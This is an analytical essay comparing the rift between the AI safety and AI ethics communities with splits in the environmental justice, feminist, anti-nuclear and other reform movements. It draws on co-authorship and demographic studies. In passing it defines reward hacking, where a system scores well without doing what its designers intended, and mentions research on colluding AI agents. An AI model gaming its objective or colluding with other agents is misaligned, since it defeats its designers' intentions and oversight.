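# Splits within other reform movements compared with the split between AI safety and AI ethics

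## The split between AI safety and AI ethics, and what counts as a similar rift

AI safety and AI ethics are communities of researchers and campaigners who study the harm artificial intelligence can do and want companies and governments to prevent it. People in AI safety concentrate on severe dangers from very capable systems, above all that humans will lose control of them. People in AI ethics concentrate on injustice that existing systems already cause or deepen, such as discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Both communities distrust unrestrained AI development, but they have publicly attacked each other's priorities for several years. The environmental, climate, anti-nuclear, feminist, animal and global health movements have had splits that look similar at first, and their histories are evidence about what divides people who want AI reformed.

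### Two communities

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sees the fields as differing mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers study what happens once AI can rival humanity in a contest for control. Ethics researchers work on biased decisions, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. Many writers call these "long-term" and "near-term" issues. Häggström, a mathematician whose work is mostly on the safety side, would drop the labels because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

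The AI ethics community has its own conferences. The organisers of FAT* (2018), since renamed FAccT, announced more than 450 attendees for its first meeting, from computer science, law, the social sciences and other fields. A second conference, AIES, began the same year. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. Safety researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, through the laboratories that employ them, as preprints, and on forums such as LessWrong.

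*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) traces AI safety to the philosophical writing of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. It also credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned that worry into engineering problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, has strongly influenced the field by treating the prevention of extinction as a moral priority. AI ethics draws instead on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the study of how society and technology shape each other. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified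 objective, while an ethics researcher tends to ask whose interests the objective served and which old inequality the system has copied.

The quarrel became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how other researchers who worked on AI's harms criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks while companies were already hurting people. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The argument is that talent, money and attention are finite, so directing them to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for people who are suffering now, many of them in marginalised groups.

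According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers also object to who makes up the safety community. They describe it as a closed circle of highly educated white men from comfortable backgrounds, who mistake their own worries for humanity's and can overlook harms to minorities. Some add that companies punished them professionally for raising problems and then embraced the language of safety.

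Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the loss of control as science fiction or religion without arguing against it. If the danger is real, they say, work on bias alone will not prevent it. They also find many of the ethics community's recommendations hard to use, because engineers cannot tell from a demand for justice or inclusion what to change in a model. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet but concluded that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though his sympathy for the safety side may have influenced that judgment. Bristow and colleagues record safety advocates dismissing ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status, so the contempt, at least, has been mutual.

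### How far apart they are

Open letters and social media could make a quarrel among a few loud people look like a divided field, so Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and AIES, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442. They scored each paper by its mix of keywords and each author by their papers. Their author analysis covered the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

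Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same camp. If 100 pairs of co-authors included 47 with two safety researchers, 36 with two ethics researchers, and 17 with one of each, homophily would be 83%. If the same people had paired up without regard to camp, it would be only about 50%. The actual result was 83.1%. Homophily is lower when calculated for each camp separately, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because each mixed pair counts against both camps.

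Part of that 83% probably comes from the method. Authors are labelled by their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label because they share a paper, whether or not they prefer to work within their own camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled, but shuffling breaks the link between shared papers and shared labels, so the comparison cannot correct for this effect. The camps are also less distinct than the 83% suggests, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The three percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation either assigned these people to a side or left them out.

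The paper's abstract adds that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two camps. With shuffled labels the figure was 86.4%, so the network would depend on a few prolific people almost as heavily if there were no camps. The share of pairs who can reach each other is a better sign of separation. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is a real but modest gap.

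Co-authorship doesn't show whether the two communities study different things. To find out, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. Of these, 1,770 came from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 were safety papers from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and other researchers. They counted characteristic words and used a computer to measure how similar the texts were, and one of them sorted every paper by the risks and remedies it discussed.

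Some subjects appear almost entirely in one side's papers. Ethics papers cover the management of workers by algorithm, environmental inequity and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions. Ethics researchers also often involve affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety papers cover systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Both sides study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use. Their papers have also grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

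Roytburg and Miller infer from this kind of overlap that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That inference is hasty, because two groups can share a topic and want different things from it. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decision so that someone can be held responsible for a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four ways in which the communities deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they decline to discuss the dispute, often in the name of neutrality. In compartmentalized coexistence, they share a conference but sit on separate panels. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, the two sides set out their disagreements openly and work together on problems they both recognise. Gyevnár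 and Kasirzadeh do not examine the sociology of the two communities, though they allow that it, along with money and politics, may be the main cause of the confrontation.

### Who belongs to each community

Survey data could help test the charge that safety researchers are all alike, but no survey appears to have asked the safety and ethics communities the same questions. The available figures cover different groups of people in different years and were collected using different methods.

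*Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) examined 381 papers from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, between 2018 and 2020, using a program to guess authors' sex and race from their names. Acuna and Liang estimated that 67.6% of authors were men, compared with 78.8% at ten leading computer science conferences. They were surprised to find that the ethics authors were 52% white, compared with 37.2% at the computer science conferences, and that the Black share, 3.4%, was not significantly different from the share at those conferences. About 74% of the ethics authorship came from the United States, while China, the second-largest contributor to the computer science conferences, hardly appeared.

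In a more recent study of language technology research, *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) looked up the 50 most prominent authors for each of fifteen keywords. Women made up 34% of those associated with fairness, bias and ethics, and 18% of the rest. Researchers based in Asia were again scarcer on the ethics side, at 10% compared with 27%. The ethics community is also more American than the fields around it.

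*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 AI safety researchers. Nearly all were recruited through LessWrong, so the sample over-represents that forum's regulars. Respondents were 84% male, with about nine men to each woman, and mostly under 30. The balance has shifted among newcomers. In winter 2023–24, MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, had four men to each woman among its fellows and twelve to one among their mentors. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. Women made up 31% of applicants, up from 24% three cohorts earlier.

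Women hold 27% of AI jobs at AI companies, according to LinkedIn figures in Carrier Management (2026). The share of women among people now trying to enter AI safety is about the same, and nearly as high as it was at the ethics conferences some years ago. The imbalance that ethics researchers complain about looks strongest among the senior people who set the agenda, though applicants are not yet researchers and the comparison is rough.

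There is little usable data on race for the safety side. MATS collects the information, but missing answers and small groups make it hard to interpret. Surveys of the whole field don't help much either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that polled experts in several rounds, had 272 participants. Of these, 68.4% were men and only two were known to be based in Africa, but the totals cover people from across the study of AI risk, not just the safety side.

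### What makes a division a rift

A rift is a lasting division between groups that want change in the same field, in which each side disputes the other's priorities or standing. Usually one side, the mainstream groups, has most of the money, staff and access to officials. The other side, the challengers, accuses them of neglect, exclusion or timidity.

Two groups can also work on different problems without quarrelling, as heart surgeons and anti-smoking campaigners do. This division of labour would also produce high homophily, so Roytburg and Miller's figures show separation but don't establish a rift. The evidence for a rift is the dispute itself: the replies to the 2023 letter, the demands that safety researchers stop talking about extinction, and each side's refusal to credit the other's expertise. A rift also differs from opposition, because opponents reject the change that reformers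 want. AI accelerationists, who want development to go faster, oppose both communities. The definition requires only that the two groups want change in the same field, so it covers AI safety and AI ethics even if, as some people would argue, they were never parts of one movement.

The two sides of a rift may differ in demographics (race, sex, class or nationality) or in status (credentials, money, institutional position or access to power). These differences often occur together, and it matters which one drives the rift. In AI, ethics researchers say that safety organisations recruit better on campuses and place more sympathisers near governments, while some safety advocates dispute that the imbalance exists. Credentials divide the sides less clearly. By Acuna and Liang's count, Google supplied more of the authorship at the early ethics conferences than any other institution, with Carnegie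 Mellon, IBM and Stanford close behind.

Repair is movement towards shared demands, shared money and posts, or an end to public attacks, and a rift can heal in one of these ways but not another. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds a conference for both the AI safety and AI ethics communities. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited mainly there for its survey of both groups, because the FAccT and AIES conferences lack a substantial technical safety contingent. A shared conference is a small repair, and the two communities can still have separate careers and funders.

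### Who the people are, or what they believe

The comparison with other movements is meant to show whether the AI split comes from who the people are or from what they believe. There is a good case for belief. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the dispute stems partly from a disagreement over probability. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think this is very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. Anyone who accepts the safety researchers' estimate will rank the problems differently from someone who rejects it, whatever their backgrounds.

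But background may affect which problems a person takes up. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) reports that machine-learning researchers from underrepresented groups are more likely than others to study AI's effects on society. Tint suggests reasons including personal experience, a warmer welcome and role models, none of which requires a prior view about extinction. If the split comes from who the people are, it should narrow as the two communities' members become more alike and share posts. If it comes from belief, the argument would continue even if the safety community had as many women and people of color as the ethics community.

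In AI, background, belief and institution vary together, so the AI case alone cannot show which of them explains the split. Six older movements combine them differently, which allows some of the rival explanations to be tested one at a time. American environmental groups were accused of being white organisations indifferent to pollution in communities of color. The federal government later took up the challengers' cause, so this case also shows the effect of official recognition. Women of color told mainstream feminists that they had mistaken the interests of white, middle-class women for those of all women, and ethics researchers make a similar criticism of how safety researchers talk about humanity. Climate campaigners feared that planning for damage would weaken the effort to cut emissions, which is a decades-old version of the distraction argument. In global health, pandemic security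 and health equity draw on some of the same donors and agencies, so it is possible to check whether funding one reduces funding for the other. Arms-control specialists and anti-nuclear activists differed in expertise and in access to officials, so their case can help test whether status explains a split. Animal advocates divided over whether to treat animals better or to stop using them, which makes theirs the most likely case of a rift over goals alone.

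## Four explanations of why reformers split

Background and belief are two possible causes of a rift. Research on social movements adds competition for money and attention, and the way movements organise and grow. In *Infighting and Insurrection*, a review of decades of work on quarrels among activists, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) note that scholars of the 1990s and 2000s tended to explain conflict by a single cause. Together, these scholars proposed many causes, including racism and sexism among members, economic interests, changes of generation and disagreements over tactics. Researchers who look for one cause in a case study will usually find it, so it helps to work out beforehand what each explanation predicts.

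### Exclusion and status

People who explain rifts by exclusion think mainstream priorities look neutral only because those who would object have no say in setting them. In their view, mainstream groups hire people like themselves, fund projects they recognise, and call challengers political or amateurish when they complain. Better arguments can't end such a rift, because the mainstream groups decide which arguments count.

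The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of gatekeeping "boundary work": describing science selectively so that a rival activity falls outside it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he studied how scientists draw the line in practice. When the Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted to contrast science with religion, he told audiences that science was useful and based on observation. When he compared it with engineering, he called it theoretical and said it needed no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad*. Both descriptions supported his requests for public money.

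Boundary work can extend a profession's authority into a rival's territory, or protect the profession from blame for what others do with its discoveries. The most relevant use here is monopoly, in which insiders expel competitors by labelling them pseudo-scientists. Gieryn's example is phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal character. Until about 1820 George Combe, its leading advocate in Edinburgh, had a popular reputation as a real scientist. The city's anatomists argued that he had religious and political motives, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he bypassed experts by appealing to the public. Combe replied that the experts could hardly judge phrenology fairly, since they had already shown contempt for it.

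The anatomists won the dispute, and Combe remained an outsider. Edinburgh University refused him a professorship, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Scientists nevertheless took some of phrenology's ideas into physiological psychology. An establishment can evidently adopt its challengers' ideas while keeping the challengers out. On the exclusion explanation, this does not end the split, because ending it requires giving the challengers posts, money and a share in deciding what the problem is.

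Phrenology was also wrong, which limits what we can conclude from the case. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists were guarding their status but also had a good scientific objection, so evidence of boundary work doesn't show that an exclusion was unjust. It doesn't show bad faith either. Gieryn points out that science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall's descriptions of it were true even though he chose whichever one suited the occasion.

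Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh apply the idea to AI, describing communities that police who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of AI safety, make a harsher argument about power. They trace AI safety and AI accelerationism to the same family of techno-optimistic movements, which they connect to eugenics and racism. Torres concludes that even safety researchers who want a slowdown can't be trusted, because they will join the race once they think the technical problem is solved. Häggström, who reports these views to attack them, calls the method "grievance archaeology". The argument is itself boundary work, since it excludes safety researchers from the group of legitimate reformers.

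### Disagreement about facts and goals

A simpler possibility is that both sides believe what they say. In AI, the two sides' different estimates of the danger would then be enough to keep them apart. People who favour this explanation often find talk of status evasive, because it explains why an opponent holds a view without addressing whether the view is true.

In 1993, the sociologist Robert Benford studied such arguments in the nuclear disarmament movement. He called them frame disputes, where a frame is an account of what is wrong and what people should do about it. Activists can disagree about the diagnosis, meaning which problem is most urgent and what causes it. They can agree on the diagnosis but disagree about the remedy. Or they can agree on both but argue about how to win support, which Benford called a dispute over resonance.

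All of these occur in AI. One dispute over diagnosis is whether a harmful system reflects a badly specified objective or its owner's interests, and one over remedy is whether to halt the training of powerful models or regulate the ones already in use. Häggström raises a concern about resonance. He still accepts the argument that preventing extinction matters because of the vast number of people who could live in the future, but he has lost enthusiasm for using it in public because it may make the danger sound remote to people who could themselves die within years. Disputes over resonance should be the easiest to settle, since campaigners can try out different messages, whereas a dispute over diagnosis may last until events settle it.

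Häggström thinks the central question is whether the danger of extinction is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom he identifies as an AI ethicist, dismisses it as a "ghost story". If she is right, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere, but if the danger is real, silencing safety researchers would be reckless.

Häggström shares the safety side's complaint that its critics rarely answer its arguments, and he looks for psychological reasons. One is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a danger that kills everyone alike. He admits that this is speculation. Similar reasoning applies to the safety side, because people who have built careers on preventing extinction have their own motives to believe in the risk. This reasoning also makes the explanations harder to tell apart, because if social position shapes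 belief, a split can be a sincere disagreement and still depend on who belongs to each side.

Disagreement divided people who had been working together in the early years of the National Organization for Women (NOW), an American feminist group. According to Ghaziani and Kretschmer, conservative members from Ohio walked out when NOW decided to support abortion rights, and they later founded the Women's Equity Action League. Many members with ties to labour unions left over the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have overturned special protections for working women that the unions had fought for. Both groups left after losing an argument about goals, and a more diverse leadership might not have kept them.

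If disagreement explains a split, the rift should persist even if diversity improves, and close when beliefs or goals converge. The Ohio members' case suggests that two organisations can stay separate even after they agree. Their new organisation added support for abortion rights to its own platform a few years after the walkout.

### Competition for attention and money

Until the 1970s most American sociologists thought movements arose from grievances, when people who suffered came to share a belief about the cause and organised. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) proposed assuming that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement. Whether a movement forms then depends on whether anyone has the money, labour and organisation to use that discontent. Their example is the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older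 people. A lobbying group created by the labour federation AFL-CIO organised the elderly only after a bill was before Congress.

McCarthy and Zald call organisations that pursue similar goals a social movement industry, by analogy with firms that sell similar products. The analogy suggests that allies quarrel because they compete for the same donors, volunteers and journalists. Their shared goals give them reason to cooperate, but this competition means they have more to gain from each other's losses than unrelated groups do.

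Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, turned this into a series of hypotheses, which they illustrated with examples but did not test. One is that conflict between similar groups grows when money becomes scarce. The NAACP, the largest American civil rights organisation, and its Legal Defense Fund separated in 1957 to keep donations to the fund tax-deductible. Donors confused the two for 22 years, but the NAACP did not try to stop the fund from using its initials until 1979, when money for civil rights was becoming scarce. When the American Civil Liberties Union expanded into anti-war work and women's rights in the early 1970s, it began competing with many existing groups but caused little open conflict, at a time when donations were growing.

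Zald and McCarthy accept that conflict becomes more bitter as groups move apart in their goals and tactics. But they observe that small, demanding groups often fight hardest with groups that outsiders can barely tell apart from them. The feud between the Nation of Islam and Malcolm X's breakaway organisation became murderous. The disagreement explanation doesn't easily account for this, because it implies that similar groups should get along best. Zald and McCarthy argue that these groups fight hard because they put so much time and effort into each member that each lost recruit sets them back more.

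In AI, the distraction argument is a version of this explanation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. Häggström points out that the argument assumes a fixed pool of attention and money. If publicity for AI safety makes people worry about AI in general, some of the new attention and money may go to AI ethics. He considers this an open empirical question, although the two preliminary studies he cites lean towards a gain for both fields.

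If competition causes rifts, they should ease when resources grow, or when funders earmark money for each side so that neither can gain funding by discrediting the other. But the source of the money may matter as much as the amount. Zald and McCarthy expect publicly known grants from institutions to increase conflict. They cite New York's tenants' movement, where new institutional funding led to more organisations and more competition among them. They argue that where there are few funders, groups that miss out attack the legitimacy of those that succeed. A large and visible grant to one side could therefore make a rift worse even as the field's total budget rises.

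Reform groups can also avoid conflict by specialising. When police arrested members of the Congress of Racial Equality during the Freedom Rides, the 1961 protests against segregated buses, the NAACP strained its budget to defend them in court. The two groups had agreed on who did what, and neither could easily have done the other's job.

### Organisation and timing

Passionate people who can't know which strategy will work are bound to argue. Scholars who stress organisation ask why only some of these arguments split a group, and why the split happens when it does. They look for answers in how the group makes decisions and in what is happening around it.

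The sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups from a 150-year period. *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* (Kretschmer, 2025) reports his finding that centralised groups with a clear hierarchy were best at avoiding splits, while decentralised groups were far more vulnerable to them. Students for a Democratic Society, a leading organisation in the movement against the Vietnam War, encouraged all its members to take part in decisions, which became unworkable as membership grew and opinions diverged. Gamson counted only formal splits, so his figures can't show which groups quarrelled but stayed together.

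In 1997 Deborah Balser compared Students for a Democratic Society with the radical environmental group Earth First!, a civil rights group and a labour federation. She found that splits also depended on factors outside the organisations: access to government, repression and infiltration by the authorities, the supply of money and relations with other groups. When the students' chances of influencing policy shrank, one wing became more willing to use violence and another warned that violence would alienate the public, a dispute that could begin without any change in the members' backgrounds.

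Success can be just as disruptive. Kretschmer says growth brings in people who have no personal ties to the founders and may want different things. The Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition founded in 1977, began with established peace groups that opposed nuclear weapons. Local activists who were also worried about nuclear power soon became the majority and pulled the coalition towards that issue. Victory creates a similar problem, since people who agreed on one demand may not agree on the next.

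Sympathetic officials also divide movements, because keeping their support usually means asking for less. This pressure helped split the 1980s campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Zald and McCarthy think conflict is almost certain once the authorities treat some groups as legitimate representatives and ignore the rest. The ignored groups accuse the recognized ones of selling out.

Kretschmer argues that splits are common when a movement is popular and well funded, because dissidents can leave more easily and have less reason to compromise. Outsiders rarely notice these splits, since the original organisation survives. When a movement declines, people look for someone to blame, and the old quarrels get the attention. One study concluded that disagreements in the British anti-nuclear movement had existed from the start but became much more visible as the movement shrank. The year a rift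 became famous is therefore a poor guide to when it began or what caused it.

This is compatible with the idea that scarcity causes conflict, because scarcity makes groups attack their neighbours, while plenty makes it easier to start a new group. Outside threats also affect single organisations and alliances differently, since an organisation under attack has to agree on a strategy, whereas allies need only agree on the threat. Balser found that outside pressure makes disagreement within an organisation harder to contain. Zald and McCarthy expect separate organisations to cooperate when the authorities threaten their existence, as Republican and left-wing student groups did at Berkeley in 1964 when the university restricted political organising.

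If organisation and timing cause splits, then splits should follow victories, bursts of growth and new access to officials. Clear decision-making rules should help prevent them, as should national organisations that don't interfere with their local branches. Kretschmer also advises coalitions to campaign only on what all their members share. Some splits will never heal, and she doesn't think all of them need to.

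Writers on AI seem to have used this explanation least. Häggström comes closest, observing that complaints about AI safety surged after two open letters in the spring of 2023, when the subject suddenly became popular. The timing fits this explanation, but competition for attention would have produced the same surge. Gamson's results are harder to apply, because AI safety and AI ethics were never a single organisation. Ghaziani and Kretschmer complain that movement research in general does too little to distinguish conflict within organisations from conflict between them.

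### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | When rifts form | What should repair them | What should not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and status | Mainstream groups keep posts, money and the definition of the problem to themselves | Sharing all three with challengers | Adopting the challengers' demands without giving them power |
| Disagreement | Beliefs or goals diverge | Evidence, events or arguments that bring them together | A more diverse membership |
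| Competition | Similar groups face shrinking funds, or watch a rival win a visible grant | More money, earmarked money or an agreed division of work | Agreement on goals while money stays short |
| Organisation and timing | Growth, victory or official favour strains weak decision-making | Clear rules, local freedom and narrow coalitions | More money, which makes leaving easier |

The most useful cases for comparing these explanations are those in which only one factor changed. Suppose a mainstream group adopts its challengers' demands but keeps the same leaders and budget. If the attacks stop, disagreement was probably the cause, and if they continue, exclusion becomes more likely. If the group instead gives challengers seats on its board while the two sides still want different things, an end to the attacks would suggest exclusion was the cause. A sharp rise in funding separates the other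 two explanations, because competition predicts fewer attacks, while organisation and timing predict more new groups.

The explanations are seldom easy to separate in real cases. Grants pay for jobs, and official recognition often brings both grants and jobs. More than one explanation can also be true, since a burst of growth may determine when a rift opens and a disagreement about goals may determine what people fight over. New members can change a group's beliefs, too. If a mainstream group has both recruited its challengers and changed its priorities, the best evidence is whether the attacks stopped when the recruits arrived or only once the group began to spend its money differently.

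## Were people of color shut out of the conservation groups, or did they want something else?

The split between America's large conservation groups and the environmental justice movement seems to have involved more than exclusion. Environmental justice activists campaign against the heavy share of pollution that falls on poor communities and communities of color. In 1990 they accused the big groups of racist hiring, and the groups promised to recruit more widely. But most of the activists' complaints were about other things, and one of the people involved has since denied that they were asking to join.

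### How the rift opened

In 1978 waste haulers illegally dumped oil containing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along more than 200 miles of roadside in North Carolina. State officials decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. When the trucks arrived in September 1982, residents and civil rights activists lay down in the road. Police arrested more than 500 people over the following weeks, but the state finished the landfill.

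The United Church of Christ, whose staff had joined the protest, then investigated whether Warren County was typical. *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, published by its Commission for Racial Justice in 1987, compared ZIP codes with and without a commercial hazardous waste facility. On average, people of color made up 12% of residents in ZIP codes with no facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with several or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race was a better predictor of where facilities were located than household income or house prices. The study looked at only one point in time, so it couldn't show whether companies had picked these neighbourhoods or whether people of color had moved in after the land became cheap.

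Richard Moore directed the Southwest Organizing Project, a group in Albuquerque that registered voters and organised in polluted neighbourhoods. He told High Country News that the big conservation groups had no interest in cleaning up such places and didn't regard the work as environmental. When he asked to take part in Earth Day, the organisers told him that his issues, which included uranium mining and contaminated groundwater, weren't relevant. This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, except that the organisers were defining the limits of a subject rather than a profession. For Moore's group, the environment included the places where people live, work, play, pray and go to school.

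Two open letters followed in early 1990. The Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project, a New Orleans group that had begun by campaigning for poor tenants, joined other social justice groups in condemning the "whiteness" of the movement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, the groups asked the largest organisations to start working on pollution in minority communities. In March, Moore's group wrote to the president of the National Wildlife Federation and sent copies to nine other organisations, including the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Activists called the ten organisations the Group of Ten.

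The two sides differed in status as well as race. The big groups had hundreds of thousands of members, comfortable offices and their own polling operations, and they worked mainly by lobbying Congress and suing. The local groups typically had fewer than 100 members and met in homes or churches. In Ponca City, Oklahoma, residents found orange sludge in their basements and camped on the lawn of the state Capitol for three months. They eventually won a $23 million settlement from the oil company Conoco. Their neighbourhood was racially mixed, so the big groups had neglected some white people too.

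The same is true of those who signed the Albuquerque letter. High Country News describes all 100 or so signatories as people of color, but two months after the letter its organisers wrote of "Third World and other community leaders". They used "Third World" for people of color in the United States as well as for poor countries.

### Complaints about land, demands about staff

The Southwest Organizing Project (1990) gave six examples of how the Group of Ten had failed to answer to the people its work affected. Four were about land and natural resources:

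- The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a law creating El Malpais National Monument in New Mexico. The monument took in 13,000 acres that the Pueblo of Acoma considered its ancestral land.
- Conservationists who worked with the Sierra Club wanted another monument to protect ancient rock drawings near Albuquerque. Part of the site belonged to the Chicano heirs of an old land grant, who opposed selling all of it.
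- The Nature Conservancy and the Audubon Society opposed sheep grazing in two wildlife areas. The sheep belonged to a Chicano-run development project in one of the poorest parts of the country.
- The National Wildlife Federation had taken part in debt-for-nature swaps, in which a poor country signs over land to conservation groups and creditors cancel part of its debt. The signatories doubted that this was good for the country or for the people who lived on the land.

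A conservation group with many Chicano employees would still have had to decide whether sheep could graze in a wildlife reserve. The signatories disagreed with the conservationists about what land is for. They also accused the big groups of protecting the environment "on the backs of working people" by helping to shut down the industries that employed them.

In another example, the signatories listed corporate donors to the Group of Ten, including Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and argued that no organisation could represent poisoned communities while answering to polluters. Only one of the six examples was about hiring. There, the signatories said that the lack of people of color on executive staffs and boards reflected a history of racism, and that racism was a root cause of the groups' inaction.

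The demands were mostly about staffing. The signatories told the groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff, at all levels. They also wanted a breakdown of existing staff of color by job, salary and length of service, and an end to fundraising in their communities until the two sides had met. They did not ask any group to change its position on a monument, let the sheep graze or return a donation.

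No group could have hired enough people of color to reach 35% in two months. The president of the Wilderness Society told the Los Angeles Times that five of its 130 professional employees were minorities, so it would have had to recruit more than 60 professionals of color to reach that share without dismissing anyone. In practice, the signatories were telling the groups to stay out of their communities.

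They probably combined complaints about land with demands about staff because they thought the groups' hiring had contributed to the land problems. People of color suffered the results of conservation policy, they wrote, but were "never full participants in the decision-making". On this view, the groups supported the El Malpais bill because nobody from Acoma helped make the decision, and they would have chosen differently with other staff. This treats a disagreement about goals as a result of exclusion, which might be wrong. A group with Acoma staff could have heard their objections and still supported the monument.

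### Whether they were asking to join

Michael Leon Guerrero, who was on the project's staff in 1990, thinks environmentalists have misunderstood the letters. In *Letter of intent*, a reply to High Country News about twenty years later, he wrote that people of color had been inviting environmentalists into a wider struggle for economic and social justice, and had not wanted to be included in the environmental movement and its agenda. He also objected to calling the letter an accusation, saying it was a factual account of fights then under way.

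The 1990 text supports him only in part. It demanded that people of color make up 35–40% of an organisation's staff, which is a demand for inclusion. But he is right that the signatories did not want to help with the existing agenda, and the first response from the big groups suggests that those groups missed this. They arranged meetings and promised to recruit more minorities, which would have been enough if the quarrel had been mainly about jobs. They also promised more projects in minority communities, and the Natural Resources Defense Council soon joined a lawsuit against a planned toxic waste incinerator in Vernon, a minority neighbourhood of Los Angeles.

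A less famous letter helps to separate the two motives. In May 1990 the activists, now organised as the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice (1990), wrote to Greenpeace and eight other groups that had already helped communities of color. The network thanked these allies warmly but said that their leadership had too few people of color. It recommended that people of color make up half of their staff and board within a year, a higher figure than the one for the Group of Ten. If the activists had disagreed with conservation groups only over goals, these allies should have satisfied them. So the activists wanted jobs and board seats even where they agreed about the work, though agreement had removed nearly all the hostility.

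The network also asked its allies not to compete with local groups for donations. Money was also a grievance in the Group of Ten's case. Gerry Stover, a Black recruiter whom the Sierra Club and other groups had hired to find minority staff, told the Los Angeles Times that some local groups were "jealous" of the attention and money the big groups received. The newspaper said foundations might soon start to prefer small, diverse groups to large white ones.

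In October 1991 about 650 people attended the first National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington. The delegates adopted 17 principles of environmental justice, none of which was about jobs in conservation groups. Their aims went much further than the hiring demands. They called for an end to the production of toxic waste, compensation for its victims, respect for treaties with Native peoples and safe workplaces. They also opposed military occupation and claimed a right to take part as equals at every level of decision-making.

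Michael Fischer of the Sierra Club and John Adams of the Natural Resources Defense Council sat on stage at the summit through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to answer. Fischer used his to say he was committed to making environmental justice part of his organisation. High Country News reports that the March letter had annoyed him at first because he had fasted with the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez and did not think the charge of racism fitted him, though he thought it fitted the club. Before the letter arrived, he had been trying to persuade a reluctant board to fund communities fighting toxic dumps and uranium mines. One board member, trembling with anger, told him he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization".

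The argument over the Sierra Club's mission was older than the quarrel about race. In *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, Karpf (2025) recalls that in the 1960s a Sierra Club director dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book on pesticides had alarmed the country, as "some woman who is not a scientist". He thought pesticides would distract the club from protecting wilderness. The club took up pollution anyway. Disputes over its mission can evidently start without a racial division, though the remark about Carson suggests that status and sex played a part.

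### The belief that minorities cared less

Conservation leaders said their staffs were white because few minorities applied. Fischer said this in 1990, although the club advertised in ethnic newspapers and used a recruiter. At a conference sponsored by the oil company Chevron, he was embarrassed to see how many of the company's environmental managers were people of color. Chevron had found applicants, so there must have been more of them than he thought.

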